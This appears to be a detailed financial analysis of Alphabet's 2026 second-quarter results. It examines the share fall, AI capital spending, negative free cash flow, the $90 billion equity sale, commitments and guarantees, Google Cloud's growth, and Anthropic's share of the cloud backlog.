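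Investors had other worries on 22 June too. SpaceX shares fell 10%, which would have reduced the value of Alphabet's stake by roughly $10 billion. Amazon's shares were down about 4%, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet Sinks 6%, Amazon Slides 4% Amid AI Capex Anxiety* (2026) attributed the falls to general worry about AI spending. Amazon had not lost the two researchers, so the gap of 2 or 3 percentage points between the two companies' falls is a better estimate of how much the departures lowered Alphabet's shares. This suggests that bad news about Google's standing in AI can lower the shares by a few percent. By 22 July, however, investors had known about the delay for days and about the departures for a month.

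Cheap Chinese models were another fairly recent worry. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which it said came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 at a fraction of the cost, according to Fortune (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Businesses were already turning to such models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models.

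If customers can get nearly the same quality for much less, Google cannot charge as much for Gemini, and the data centres behind it earn a lower return. The effect on Google Cloud is less clear, because Google can rent out the computing power needed to run open-weight models. The risk is greater if cheap models take business from the AI developers that rent from Google. Barton Crockett's team at Rosenblatt Securities warned that Cloud had "outsized exposure" to a sector that was becoming much more competitive.

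Investors had already reacted to the launch of Kimi K3 before Alphabet reported. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% on 17 July, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* named the launch as one of the reasons. The launch may still have made investors less willing to accept Alphabet's bigger AI budget five days later.

### Which disappointment mattered most?

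The first clear fall in the shares came when Ashkenazi announced the new capex range, which suggests that the spending forecasts mattered more than the other bad news. By then investors could have read about the small misses in earnings and search, and Pichai had mentioned that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing. Analysts asked about Gemini later. The misses were also too small to explain much of the fall, and the worst news about Gemini was already known.

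Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* also named rising capex as the likely cause of the first fall. Axios saw "no clear takeaway" about what investors had disliked, but its guesses were the capex forecast, the drop in operating margin since the first quarter, and the negative free cash flow.

Axios's caution is reasonable, because Ashkenazi delivered most of the bad news in one short speech. She covered harder comparisons in search, rented capacity, the higher budget for 2026, the further increase in 2027 and continued pressure on free cash flow. Share prices from that evening cannot show how much each item mattered. Investors also had good reason to treat several of them as one problem, because the more Alphabet spent on data centres, the longer its free cash flow was likely to stay weak.

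## Why did negative free cash flow matter so much?

A company can use its free cash flow to pay dividends, buy back shares or repay debt without raising money from anyone. Alphabet had produced some in every quarter since Google joined the stock market in 2004, according to FactSet data that Axios reported. In the second quarter of 2026 the figure was −$5.9 billion. (Kataria puts the fall at 74.1% from a year earlier, but a drop from $5.3 billion to below zero has to exceed 100%.)

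The shortfall equals 2.4% of the $242.5 billion that Alphabet held in cash and securities, so there was no reason to fear that the company would run out of money. But it changed the picture of Alphabet as a business whose advertising paid for everything else and left tens of billions of dollars over. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson called the quarter a "negative milestone" and told Roytburg that investors may have had a sense "that we'd never get to that point". Brad Warden, a fund manager at Nomura Asset Management who holds Alphabet, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that the big AI spenders looked cheap but were "guilty until proven innocent", because investors could no longer take their business models for granted.

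The shares fell only after Ashkenazi announced the new capex range, so the negative free cash flow alone does not seem to have moved the price. A single negative quarter could have been an accident of timing, but the bigger budget suggested that many more would follow.

### How large could the shortfall become?

The midpoint of Alphabet's guidance left $119.4 billion of capex for the second half of 2026, which allows a rough projection for those six months. The midpoint is a fair guide, since, according to Kataria, analysts raised their forecasts for the year by 7.5% after the report, which takes the consensus to about $202 billion.

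Operating cash flow is harder to predict. Alphabet produced $100.8 billion in the second half of 2025 and $84.9 billion in the first half of 2026, the latter up $21.0 billion from a year earlier. The table combines three assumptions about operating cash flow with the bottom, middle and top of the capex range.

| Operating cash flow, July–December 2026 | Free cash flow if 2026 capex is $195 billion | $200 billion | $205 billion |
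|---|---|---|---|
| $84.9 billion, as in the first half | −$29.5 billion | −$34.5 billion | −$39.5 billion |
| $100.8 billion, as in the second half of 2025 | −$13.6 billion | −$18.6 billion | −$23.6 billion |
| $121.8 billion, up $21.0 billion on the second half of 2025 | +$7.4 billion | +$2.4 billion | −$2.6 billion |

The top row is probably too pessimistic, because operating income was growing by 30% a year and Alphabet had collected far more cash in the second half of 2025 than in the first. The bottom row assumes that cash flow keeps improving at the pace of early 2026, which is possible but leaves almost no margin for error.

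Some large payments were already certain. In July, Alphabet paid $5.2 billion to settle a European antitrust fine over its Android phone software, plus interest. It had deducted the fine from profit in earlier periods but had not yet paid it. The payment lowers every figure in the table by $5.2 billion and turns the small surplus at the midpoint into a deficit of $2.8 billion. A short-term lease with a fixed cost of about $5.8 billion was also due to start in the third quarter. Given what they knew in July, investors could reasonably expect a second-half shortfall of $3 billion to $24 billion.

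The gap looks wider over a longer period. Benzinga reported that analysts expected $257 billion of capex over the next twelve months, while Alphabet had generated $185.7 billion of operating cash flow over the last twelve. If that cash flow didn't grow, Alphabet would fall $71 billion short. Even if it grew by a third, the company would be about $9 billion short. Ashkenazi gave no figure, but Morningstar expected free cash flow to stay negative for several quarters.

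### Did TPU inventory distort the quarter?

Part of the second-quarter shortfall came from TPU systems that Alphabet had built or was building but had not yet sold. The company pays for chips and other parts months before a customer takes delivery, and Ashkenazi said on Alphabet's call that this was reducing operating cash flow. Inventory, which also includes Pixel phones, rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion at the end of June.

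That increase used $7.7 billion of cash in six months. Alphabet did not publish a separate inventory figure for March, but it reported in its first-quarter filing that inventory and various other assets together used only $3.4 billion. Most of the build-up, probably $4 billion or more, therefore came in the second quarter. Without that second-quarter build-up, free cash flow would have been close to zero, perhaps slightly positive.

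Alphabet should get this money back when it delivers the systems, mostly in 2027. But if TPU sales keep growing, the company will have to keep buying parts for future orders, so some cash will stay tied up.

An increase in unpaid bills had the opposite effect, making free cash flow look better. Alphabet owed $29.1 billion for equipment and buildings at the end of June, up from $24.1 billion three months earlier. The cash flow statement counts capex only when the company pays for it. If unpaid bills had stayed at the March level, free cash flow would have been about −$10.9 billion. The two effects roughly cancel out, so −$5.9 billion is a fair description of the quarter.

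### Where the money came from

Free cash flow leaves out several other things Alphabet has to pay for. The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, using the cash flow statement in Alphabet's quarterly filing. Minus signs mark money going out.

| January–June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $63.9 billion | $84.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | −$39.6 billion | −$80.6 billion |
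| Acquisitions | −$0.4 billion | −$33.7 billion |
| Purchases of stakes in private companies and similar | −$2.3 billion | −$22.1 billion |
| Net payments on staff share awards | −$5.7 billion | −$12.1 billion |
| Dividends | −$5.0 billion | −$5.2 billion |
| Share buybacks | −$28.3 billion | 0 |
| New shares sold | 0 | $49.6 billion |
| Borrowing minus repayments | $13.0 billion | $51.0 billion |

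In early 2025, Alphabet could pay for its capital spending and most of its buybacks out of operating cash flow. A year later, it raised about $100 billion from lenders and shareholders. It needed money for acquisitions as well as data centres. The largest acquisition was Wiz, a cybersecurity company that cost $29.5 billion.

Alphabet also could not readily use all of its $242.5 billion reserve, because $80.0 billion of it was SpaceX shares that the company could not yet freely sell. Without those shares, Alphabet had $162.5 billion against about $100 billion of debt, or roughly $62 billion net of debt. That was $16 billion less than the $78 billion it had on the same basis six months earlier, at the end of 2025, even though shareholders had just put in $49.6 billion.

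Long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $77.5 billion in March and $98.2 billion in June. Ashkenazi said on the call that the company had gone from "about 16 billion" to about $100 billion in a year. Her starting figure looks low for June 2025, because Alphabet still owed $11 billion on bonds from 2016 and 2020 and had borrowed a net $13 billion in the first half of 2025, for a total of at least $24 billion. Some of that may have been short-term debt. With either starting figure, debt had at least quadrupled.

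Alphabet borrowed in dollars, euros, sterling, Swiss francs, Canadian dollars and yen, and one of its sterling bonds is due in 2126. Interest cost $1.6 billion in the second quarter, up from less than $0.4 billion a year earlier. The $1.6 billion includes $0.4 billion that Alphabet added to the cost of unfinished assets instead of deducting it from profit. The total was still only 4% of operating income, so the debt was far from a burden, and investors had more reason to notice how fast it was growing than how large it was.

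### The June share sale

On 1 June, Alphabet (2026) announced plans to sell $80 billion of stock, which Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) ranked among the largest equity deals ever. The next day, Alphabet (2026) set the prices and increased the total to $84.75 billion. The banks then used their option to buy extra stock, which brought the total to $90 billion, according to *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that worked on the deal. By 30 June, Alphabet had received only $49.6 billion.

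| Part of the sale | Announced | Final size | Received by 30 June, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | $15 billion | $20.7 billion | $20.5 billion |
| Convertible preferred stock | $15 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.1 billion |
| Shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Gradual share sales | $40 billion | up to $40 billion | 0 |
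| Total | $80 billion | up to $90 billion | $49.6 billion |

Nearly all the difference comes from the programme of gradual sales, which Alphabet had not begun to use. Fees and expenses account for the other $0.4 billion. The convertible preferred stock pays a dividend of 6.25% a year and turns into ordinary shares in May 2029. The purchase by Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company Warren Buffett built, gave the deal a respected backer.

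Alphabet plans to use about $30 billion of the gradual sales for taxes on employee shares in 2026. It pays many employees partly in stock. They owe income tax when they receive it, so the company withholds some of the shares and pays the tax in cash. Under the new arrangement it will still do this, but will also sell new shares worth the same amount and keep the proceeds.

Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* calls this an administrative change and treats $50 billion as the figure that matters to investors. That figure correctly measures the new money aimed at AI, but the other $30 billion also frees the same amount of operating cash, which Alphabet can spend on data centres.

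Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) predicted that the remaining $40 billion of share sales would hold down the share price. The direct effect should be small. At late July's price and average volume, investors traded about $10 billion of Class A shares a day, so the whole programme equals roughly four days of normal trading in that class alone. Ashkenazi also said that Alphabet had no plans to raise more equity beyond this programme.

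Public investors who paid $355.20 for each Class A share in the June sale were down 10.6% at the close on 23 July. Berkshire, which paid $351.81, was down 9.7%. If Alphabet did need to sell more stock, it would probably have to offer a lower price.

### What happened to buybacks, and what dilution means

When a company buys back shares, each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, although its board had authorised up to $69.5 billion more. It had therefore stopped buybacks at least one full quarter before free cash flow turned negative.

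Selling new shares has the opposite effect, known as dilution. If a company has 100 shares and sells one more, an investor with 10 shares goes from owning 10% to owning 9.9%. Alphabet's share count fell 1.0% during 2025, to 12.09 billion. By the end of June 2026 it had risen to 12.23 billion, slightly above its level before the 2025 buybacks.

The June deal accounts for about 86 million of the new shares, or 0.7% of the company. The preferred stock will add between 44 million and 54 million in 2029, and selling the other $40 billion at July's price would add about 126 million more. Together, these would dilute existing shareholders by about 2.2%. Morningstar also put the headline figure at 2%, but estimated the effective dilution at less than 1% after adjusting for the staff tax programme and an options contract that Alphabet bought for $1.0 billion. The contract lets Alphabet receive some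 shares back if the share price is high when the preferred stock converts.

If Alphabet sells stock at a fair price and invests the money well, dilution doesn't make shareholders poorer, because each old share is a smaller slice of a company that has grown by at least as much. Shareholders lose if the new data centres earn too little. A 2% dilution is too small to explain the fall on 23 July, and investors had known about it for seven weeks, since Alphabet announced the sale and the shares dropped 4%.

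### Cost of capital

How much a data centre must earn depends on the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for the use of their money. This applies to Alphabet's own cash too, because shareholders could otherwise have received it through buybacks and invested it elsewhere.

For an asset that lasts *n* years and has no value at the end, this formula gives the cash it must bring in each year, after running costs:

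yearly cash needed = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

If the cost of capital, *r*, is 8%, $1 billion of servers that last five years must earn about $250 million a year. At 9% they must earn $257 million, which is 3% more. A $1 billion building that lasts 25 years must earn $94 million a year at 8% and $102 million at 9%, which is 9% more. Interest rates matter more for buildings because investors wait longer to get their money back.

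With 60% of the money in servers and 40% in buildings, a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital increases the cash a data centre must generate to be worth building by about 4%. Treasury yields rose by only 0.05 points on 23 July, which on its own would add about 0.2%. The day's move in interest rates therefore made little difference to whether a data centre was worth building. The effect could have been much larger if investors decided that Alphabet was a riskier company.

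Ordinary shares cost Alphabet more than their dividend suggests. The dividend is only $0.88 a year, less than 0.3% of the July price, while the dollar bonds that Alphabet issued early in 2026 pay 4.80% on average and the preferred stock pays 6.25%, or about $1.2 billion a year. But ordinary shareholders also have a claim on all future profits, and they expect a higher return than bondholders because they are paid last if the company fails.

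Alphabet's bond prices gave little sign that lenders were alarmed. At the end of June, the market valued its bonds at $94.9 billion, or about 95 cents for each dollar of the $99.4 billion Alphabet will eventually repay, up from 93 cents six months earlier. Older bonds explain at least part of the discount. Alphabet sold some in 2020 that pay as little as 0.80% interest, and investors will buy those only at a low price when new bonds pay much more. These prices predate the July report, so they don't show how lenders reacted to the bigger budget.

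### The $811 billion of commitments

Alphabet's 23 July filing confirms the two large numbers that alarmed some readers, but both are easy to misread. One is the $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and other obligations that Alphabet has contracted to pay in future. These commitments are not debt in the usual sense, because suppliers must deliver chips, parts, electricity or other goods in return. Much of the total overlaps with the capex forecasts, and some of the parts will go into TPU systems that customers have already agreed to buy.

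The commitments limit how much Alphabet could cut spending if demand for AI disappointed in 2028. About $610 billion of the total is long-term, and Alphabet expects to complete most of its supply contracts by 2030. If it paid the whole $610 billion between mid-2027 and the end of 2030, it would spend $174 billion a year, not far below its planned capex for 2026. The true rate is lower because some energy contracts run until 2054.

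Customers had committed to pay Alphabet $519.5 billion, nearly all of it for cloud services, but Alphabet had committed to pay its suppliers far more. Search, YouTube and Gemini also need chips and bring in revenue without long contracts, so the gap is less reckless than it sounds. Alphabet had also signed $85.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, mainly for data centres.

### The $51 billion of guarantees

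Alphabet also had not spent the roughly $51 billion that Roytburg describes as "spent" on backstopping other companies' data centres. That figure is the most Alphabet could have to pay if the companies it supports failed to meet their obligations. The total consists of $43.8 billion for data centres and $7.6 billion for equipment that energy suppliers have ordered.

Such a guarantee helps a developer borrow money for a data centre whose tenant is a young AI company. Lenders may doubt that the tenant can pay rent for 15 years, but they are more willing to lend if Alphabet promises to cover missed payments. Alphabet does not have to pay for the building itself.

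Alphabet's maximum exposure shrinks as the tenant pays. If the tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the data centre or rent it to someone else. The company valued its liability for the data centre guarantees at $0.8 billion, about 2% of the maximum, which implies it considered large losses unlikely.

That estimate could prove too low if demand for AI falls. AI companies would then be most likely to default, and if they did, Alphabet would take over data centres when it already had too many of its own. In the filing, Alphabet warned of "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Luria said the guarantees reminded him of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The comparison is harsh, because Alphabet published the amounts and the terms.

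The rapid growth of these guarantees is a better reason for concern. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the year-end accounts, lists guarantees of $16.9 billion for data centres and $5.7 billion for energy equipment at the end of 2025. Six months later, the total had more than doubled, and Alphabet had agreed to provide an estimated $24.1 billion more.

### Did investors overreact?

Luria thought so, even though he had named the milestone. Alphabet's core business was producing more cash. Operating cash flow rose 41% from a year earlier, faster than revenue or operating income. Free cash flow turned negative because Alphabet chose to double capex.

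Alphabet recorded $7.1 billion of depreciation in the quarter, a rough measure of how much its equipment wore out. If it had spent only that much on replacements, it would have had about $32 billion left over. A struggling company with negative free cash flow doesn't have that option. But Pichai has argued that the risk of investing too little in AI is "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much, as quoted in Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout*.

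This is a strong argument against fears about Alphabet's finances, but a weaker one against the worry that shareholders would wait years for their money, because the supply contracts made it harder to cut spending later.

Defenders also pointed out that free cash flow over the previous twelve months was still $53.3 billion, but Alphabet earned $49.0 billion of that in the second half of 2025 and only $4.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The two strong quarters would drop out of the twelve-month total by the end of the year. If operating cash flow in the second half matched the previous year's, free cash flow for 2026 would be about −$14 billion before the European fine.

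Luria based his own case mainly on the share price. He told Roytburg that when the shares were near $400 earlier in the year, investors had valued Alphabet "as if it was the only winner" in AI. At around $320, they were valuing it as one of several winners, which he considered much more reasonable. He expected Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet all to profit for years from selling computing power, and he thought investors were giving too little attention to how fast Google Cloud was growing.

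## Was the 82% cloud growth as strong as it looked?

Luria called Google Cloud's growth "out of this world", and the headline figures support that description. Revenue was $24.77 billion, well above the consensus of about $22.5 billion. In the first quarter, Cloud's revenue had grown 63% and exceeded $20 billion for the first time, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Cloud therefore added almost $5 billion of quarterly revenue in three months.

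Profit grew even faster, with the operating margin rising from 20.7% to 35.6% in a year. Revenue rose by $11.1 billion and operating income by about $6.0 billion, or 54 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. That would be unlikely if the growth had come from discounts.

The margin slightly overstates Cloud's profitability because it leaves out Alphabet's $5.8 billion of unassigned costs, which include research behind the Gemini models that Cloud sells. If Cloud had paid a fifth of those costs, in line with its share of revenue, its margin would have been about 31%. Depreciation on the newest data centres had also barely begun to reduce the margin.

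Analysts seem to have trusted Cloud's revenue more than its margin. Kataria reports that they raised their third-quarter forecasts by 10.9% for revenue and 17.7% for operating income. The revenue upgrade was slightly larger than the 10.0% by which second-quarter revenue beat forecasts, but the operating income upgrade was well short of that quarter's 26.3% beat. Alphabet's warning about the cost of renting capacity would explain the difference.

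Pichai also said that existing customers were using over 50% more than they had committed to. Large cloud customers often promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a lower price. A customer that promised to spend $10 million and then used $15 million of services bought the extra $5 million by choice. This is good evidence of demand, though Pichai didn't say whether a few very large customers accounted for most of the excess.

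His other figures have the same limitation. Alphabet was winning new customers at more than twice the previous year's rate, and nearly 500 customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in twelve months. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost only $1 million, so those 500 customers could together be paying as little as $0.5 billion a year, about 0.5% of Cloud's annual revenue at its current pace. The number of customers is therefore little guide to where most of the revenue comes from.

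### Growth without TPU systems and Wiz

Some of the acceleration came from a new product. In the second quarter, Alphabet delivered complete TPU systems to customers' own data centres for the first time. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan put these sales at more than $1 billion, according to Benzinga. Without them, growth was just under 75%:

($24.77 billion − $1.0 billion) ÷ $13.62 billion − 1 = 74.5%

Ashkenazi said on Alphabet's call that growth had "accelerated meaningfully" even without the TPU systems. Anmuth's figure is easily consistent with that, because TPU system sales would have had to exceed $2.5 billion for growth without them to fall to the first quarter's 63%.

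TPU sales matter more for the comparison with forecasts. If analysts had expected no TPU revenue yet, $1 billion of it would account for nearly half of the $2.3 billion surprise. They had probably expected a little, since Alphabet had said that a small part of this revenue would arrive in 2026.

Selling a system also produces revenue in a different pattern from renting it out. If a customer rents chips for $1 billion over five years, Cloud records $50 million in revenue each quarter. If the customer buys the chips for $1 billion instead, Cloud records the whole amount around delivery and nothing afterward, so Alphabet has to make another sale of the same size to keep revenue from falling.

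Alphabet expects to recognize the vast majority of the revenue from its existing TPU agreements in 2027. Cloud's growth could therefore be very high that year and drop sharply afterwards. Ashkenazi declined to give a profit margin for the TPU systems when Michael Nathanson asked, so it is unclear how much of that revenue will be profit.

Alphabet does not have enough data centres to serve all its customers. Pichai told Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs that the company increasingly wanted to put TPUs in other people's data centres when customers needed only the machines. This helps Alphabet because the customer or a partner then has to find the building and the electricity, and Alphabet can keep its own space for Gemini and its own services.

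Wiz's revenue is harder to subtract because Alphabet has not said how much Wiz added to Cloud's revenue. Alphabet completed its $29.5 billion purchase of Wiz in March (Alphabet, 2026), so the second quarter was the first full one with Wiz in Cloud's results.

The purchase price puts a rough limit on how much Wiz added to Cloud's growth. If Alphabet paid 30 times Wiz's yearly sales, Wiz brought in about $250 million in the quarter and added 1.8 percentage points. At 10 times sales, which would be cheap for a fast-growing software company, it brought in about $740 million and added 5.4 points. Wiz's contribution was probably closer to 1.8 points, because buyers tend to pay high multiples of sales for companies like it.

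Wiz also reduced Cloud's margin. Alphabet said on its first-quarter call that the effect would be in the "low single-digit" percentage points for the rest of the year, according to Belcourt, a stock research site. Without Wiz, Cloud would therefore have grown slightly less and been slightly more profitable.

Without TPU systems and Wiz, cloud growth was still between 69% and 73%. That is higher than the previous quarter's 63% and the roughly 65% total growth that analysts had expected.

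### What is in the $514 billion backlog?

The backlog grew much faster than revenue. It was $108 billion in mid-2025, according to Morningstar, so it had almost quintupled in a year. More than half of that increase came in the first quarter of 2026, when the backlog nearly doubled to over $460 billion.

Ashkenazi described the contracts as mostly "typical GCP contracts from a broad mix of customers". GCP is Google Cloud Platform, the part of Cloud that sells computing power, data tools and AI models rather than office software. Investors can learn from this what the customers are buying, but not how much each one is buying, because a very large contract to rent chips to a single AI laboratory could also be a typical GCP contract.

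She did not give a figure for TPU systems when Sheridan asked. If the systems made up 10% of the backlog, they would be worth about $51 billion, nearly all of which would become revenue within the next 24 months.

The $32 billion a quarter due from existing contracts over that period is therefore less impressive. Without $51 billion of hardware, it falls to about $26 billion a quarter, hardly more than the revenue Cloud had just reported. The 10% is only an assumption because Alphabet has not published the actual figure, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

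A backlog also becomes revenue only if both sides fulfil their contracts. Alphabet counts revenue from usage-based services when the customer uses them, so a signed contract for those services brings in no revenue until there are machines to run them. A cloud company that delivers late can even lose the contract. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes a deal that lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Microsoft said in October that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving late.

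The customer has to be able to pay for years. A bank or drug company that rents servers can normally pay from its existing business, but a young AI company may be relying on revenue it does not have yet.

### How much of the backlog comes from Anthropic?

Alphabet does not publish this. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers and investors filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. It counted 18 relationships. Both sides named only four of them, none with Google. Pichai also left Anthropic out when he listed AI infrastructure customers in July, though he included a smaller laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence.

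Investors in July had one good clue to how much of Google's cloud backlog came from a single customer. In early May, the technology news site The Information had reported that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) repeated an estimate that this was more than 40% of the backlog at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* added that the deal would start in 2027 and covered five gigawatts of server capacity. If the $200 billion figure was right, Anthropic accounted for most of the backlog's increase in the first quarter.

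Better evidence came after the shares fell, when Anthropic published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to the version amended on 2 November, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. Anthropic also expects to use another $125–150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, which it leaves out of its table of firm obligations.

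| Evidence | Amount | Compared with the $514 billion backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Firm minimum in Anthropic's prospectus | $121.3 billion | 24% |
| The Information's report from May | $200 billion | 39% |
| Firm minimum plus the extra TPU computing | $246–271 billion | 48–53% |

None of the three exactly matches the June backlog. Anthropic and Google kept amending their contract until October, and Google may not count the extra TPU computing as backlog. It seems most likely that Anthropic's share of the backlog is between a quarter and two fifths. Other AI laboratories would add to the concentration, but there are no comparable figures for them.

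Some of Google's contracts with other companies for TPU systems may also depend on Anthropic's success. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* explains that some of Google's chips reach Anthropic through Broadcom, which helps Google make them. Broadcom warned in April that Anthropic's use of the added capacity depended on its "continued commercial performance".

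### Can Anthropic pay?

The contract commits Anthropic to spending a minimum amount, an average of about $16.5 billion a year. If it spends less than the minimum, a "true-up" clause requires it to pay Google the difference.

Anthropic could also pay its bills in the short run. Sean calculates that it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, about twice the $69.8 billion due to all its suppliers over the following year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter.

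The years after that are much less certain. Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure in total, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had firmly committed to pay Anthropic only about $10.8 billion, little more than 1% of what it had promised to spend. About a quarter or more of Google's backlog depends on Anthropic.

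Anthropic was trying to fix this by offering discounts to customers who signed multi-year contracts. But it also told investors that it had to expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expected its growth to slow.

### The circularity objection

Anthropic is a partly owned customer, and this led to a more basic complaint, that Alphabet was paying for its own growth. The argument goes like this:

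1. Alphabet invests in Anthropic. The Standard's *Anthropic commits to spending US$200 billion on Google's cloud and chips* puts the amount at up to $40 billion.
2. Anthropic spends the money on Google's chips and data centres.
3. Alphabet records that spending as cloud revenue. Its investment is not an expense, so its operating income rises too.
4. Anthropic uses the computing to build better models and grow, which raises the value of Alphabet's stake.
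5. The higher revenue and the bigger backlog persuade investors to pay for more data centres, and Alphabet can invest in Anthropic again.

Suppose Alphabet buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends all the money on Google Cloud. Cloud's revenue rises by $10 billion and, at the second quarter's margin, its operating income rises by about $3.6 billion. All the money came from Alphabet, which has in effect swapped computing that cost it $6.4 billion for a stake in Anthropic. Alphabet gains if that stake turns out to be worth $10 billion and loses if it is worth only $3 billion, but cloud revenue is the same either way.

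Alphabet also has some influence over how quickly Anthropic receives its funding. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on whether Anthropic reaches certain revenue targets.

However, the objection applies to only part of the contract. Even if all $40 billion came back to Google, it would cover a third of the $121.3 billion minimum. The rest must come from Anthropic's customers, lenders or other investors.

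Some of those lenders and investors are also suppliers. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chips that Anthropic leases from it. Anthropic adds the 9% interest to its debt instead of paying it in cash. Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that several names appear among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders at once.

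Luria partly shared this worry. "This ecosystem is propping itself up," he told Roytburg. But he would not call it circular, because he saw "real spend" on AI from consumers and businesses, at a rate of $120 billion a year, up from nothing two years earlier.

Anthropic's accounts, which Luria could not see in July, mostly support him. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on computing, so investors must have been paying for much of it. A year later, revenue had reached $16.3 billion and the company spent 55% of that on computing, so customers were paying enough to cover the computing bill, although Anthropic had other costs. Roughly 80% of the revenue came from businesses that pay by usage.

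Less than a third of the $8.9 billion computing bill went on serving customers directly, and most of the rest went on research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Sales can pay for this research as long as they keep growing quickly. If they slowed, Anthropic would want to cut its research first, but the minimums in its contracts would make that difficult.

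Luria's $120 billion also covers the whole industry, and it is well below the $200 billion that Alphabet alone planned to invest in 2026. His reply is convincing evidence that the demand is real, but it does not establish that there is enough demand to justify that investment.

### How much of the growth could a cautious investor count on?

Anthropic's accounts allow an estimate of how much the company contributed to Cloud's growth. Its computing and infrastructure bill was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 77% more than in the second, so the second-quarter bill was around $5.6 billion. That was about $4.4 billion more than a year earlier, when the bill was roughly $1.2 billion a quarter.

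Cloud's revenue grew by $11.1 billion over the same period. Even if Anthropic's entire bill had gone to Google, it would account for only about 40% of that growth. Anthropic also used Amazon and other suppliers, so the real share must be lower. The table removes each doubtful item in turn, assuming that Wiz brought in $250 million.

| Cloud revenue included | Growth over the year |
|---|---|
| All of it | 82% |
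| Without TPU systems | just under 75% |
| Also without Wiz | about 73% |
| Also without Anthropic, if Google received half of its bill | about 59% |
| Also without Anthropic, if Google received its whole bill | about 44% |

The last row is impossibly pessimistic, yet its growth rate is close to the 48% that all of Cloud, including Anthropic, achieved at the end of 2025. These estimates are rough because Anthropic may not record a cost in the same quarter that Google records the revenue, and the figures still include other AI laboratories. Still, about 60% seems a fair estimate of Cloud's growth without Anthropic and the two new sources of revenue.

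Investors could not have done this calculation in July. They had only an unconfirmed report that one customer made up two fifths of the backlog, and the finance chief's reference to a "broad mix". Some scepticism about the 82% was reasonable then, even though the accounts published in October suggest that most of the growth came from other customers.

The backlog is a weaker basis for predicting growth. Without the assumed $51 billion of TPU systems, existing contracts would bring in about $26 billion a quarter over the next two years. If Anthropic's minimum is spread evenly, it makes up about $4 billion of that. The remaining $22 billion is slightly less than Cloud already earned, so the contracts that look safest would only keep its revenue roughly level.

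Actual revenue should be higher, because Cloud will sign new customers and existing ones have been using more than they promised. If the other customers kept exceeding their commitments by 50%, the $22 billion would become $33 billion a quarter, provided Alphabet had enough machines to serve them.

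## Can the new data centres earn back their cost?

Even if Cloud rents out every new data centre, Alphabet's shareholders gain only if the revenue covers the buildings, machines, electricity and financing. The cost of the buildings and machines is deducted from profit over several years, as depreciation. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure doubled from a year earlier, but its depreciation rose only 43%, to $13.6 billion.

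Depreciation lags behind spending because a company spreads the cost of its servers over the years it expects them to last. If it buys $6 billion of servers every year and expects each to last six years, it records $1 billion of depreciation in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $6 billion only in the sixth. The servers bring in revenue from the start, so the profit margin looks best early on. If the company keeps raising its purchases, as Alphabet has, depreciation never catches up with spending.

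AI chips also earn most of their money when they are new. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) follows an Nvidia H100 chip bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. Rented out 70% of the time at market prices, the chip earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third. Zeoli expects it to earn about $12,000 in its sixth. Depreciation stays at $6,667 a year, so the reported profit on the chip would fall from $25,800 in the first year to about $5,300 in the sixth.

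When a fleet grows by 50% a year, most of its chips are new, and Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of the cash the fleet earns. If the fleet stops growing, that share rises to 40%. The margin would therefore fall by 9 percentage points, even if no chips failed and the accounting didn't change. Google Cloud's margin would also fall, but perhaps by less, because it uses many of its own chips and sells capacity on long contracts.

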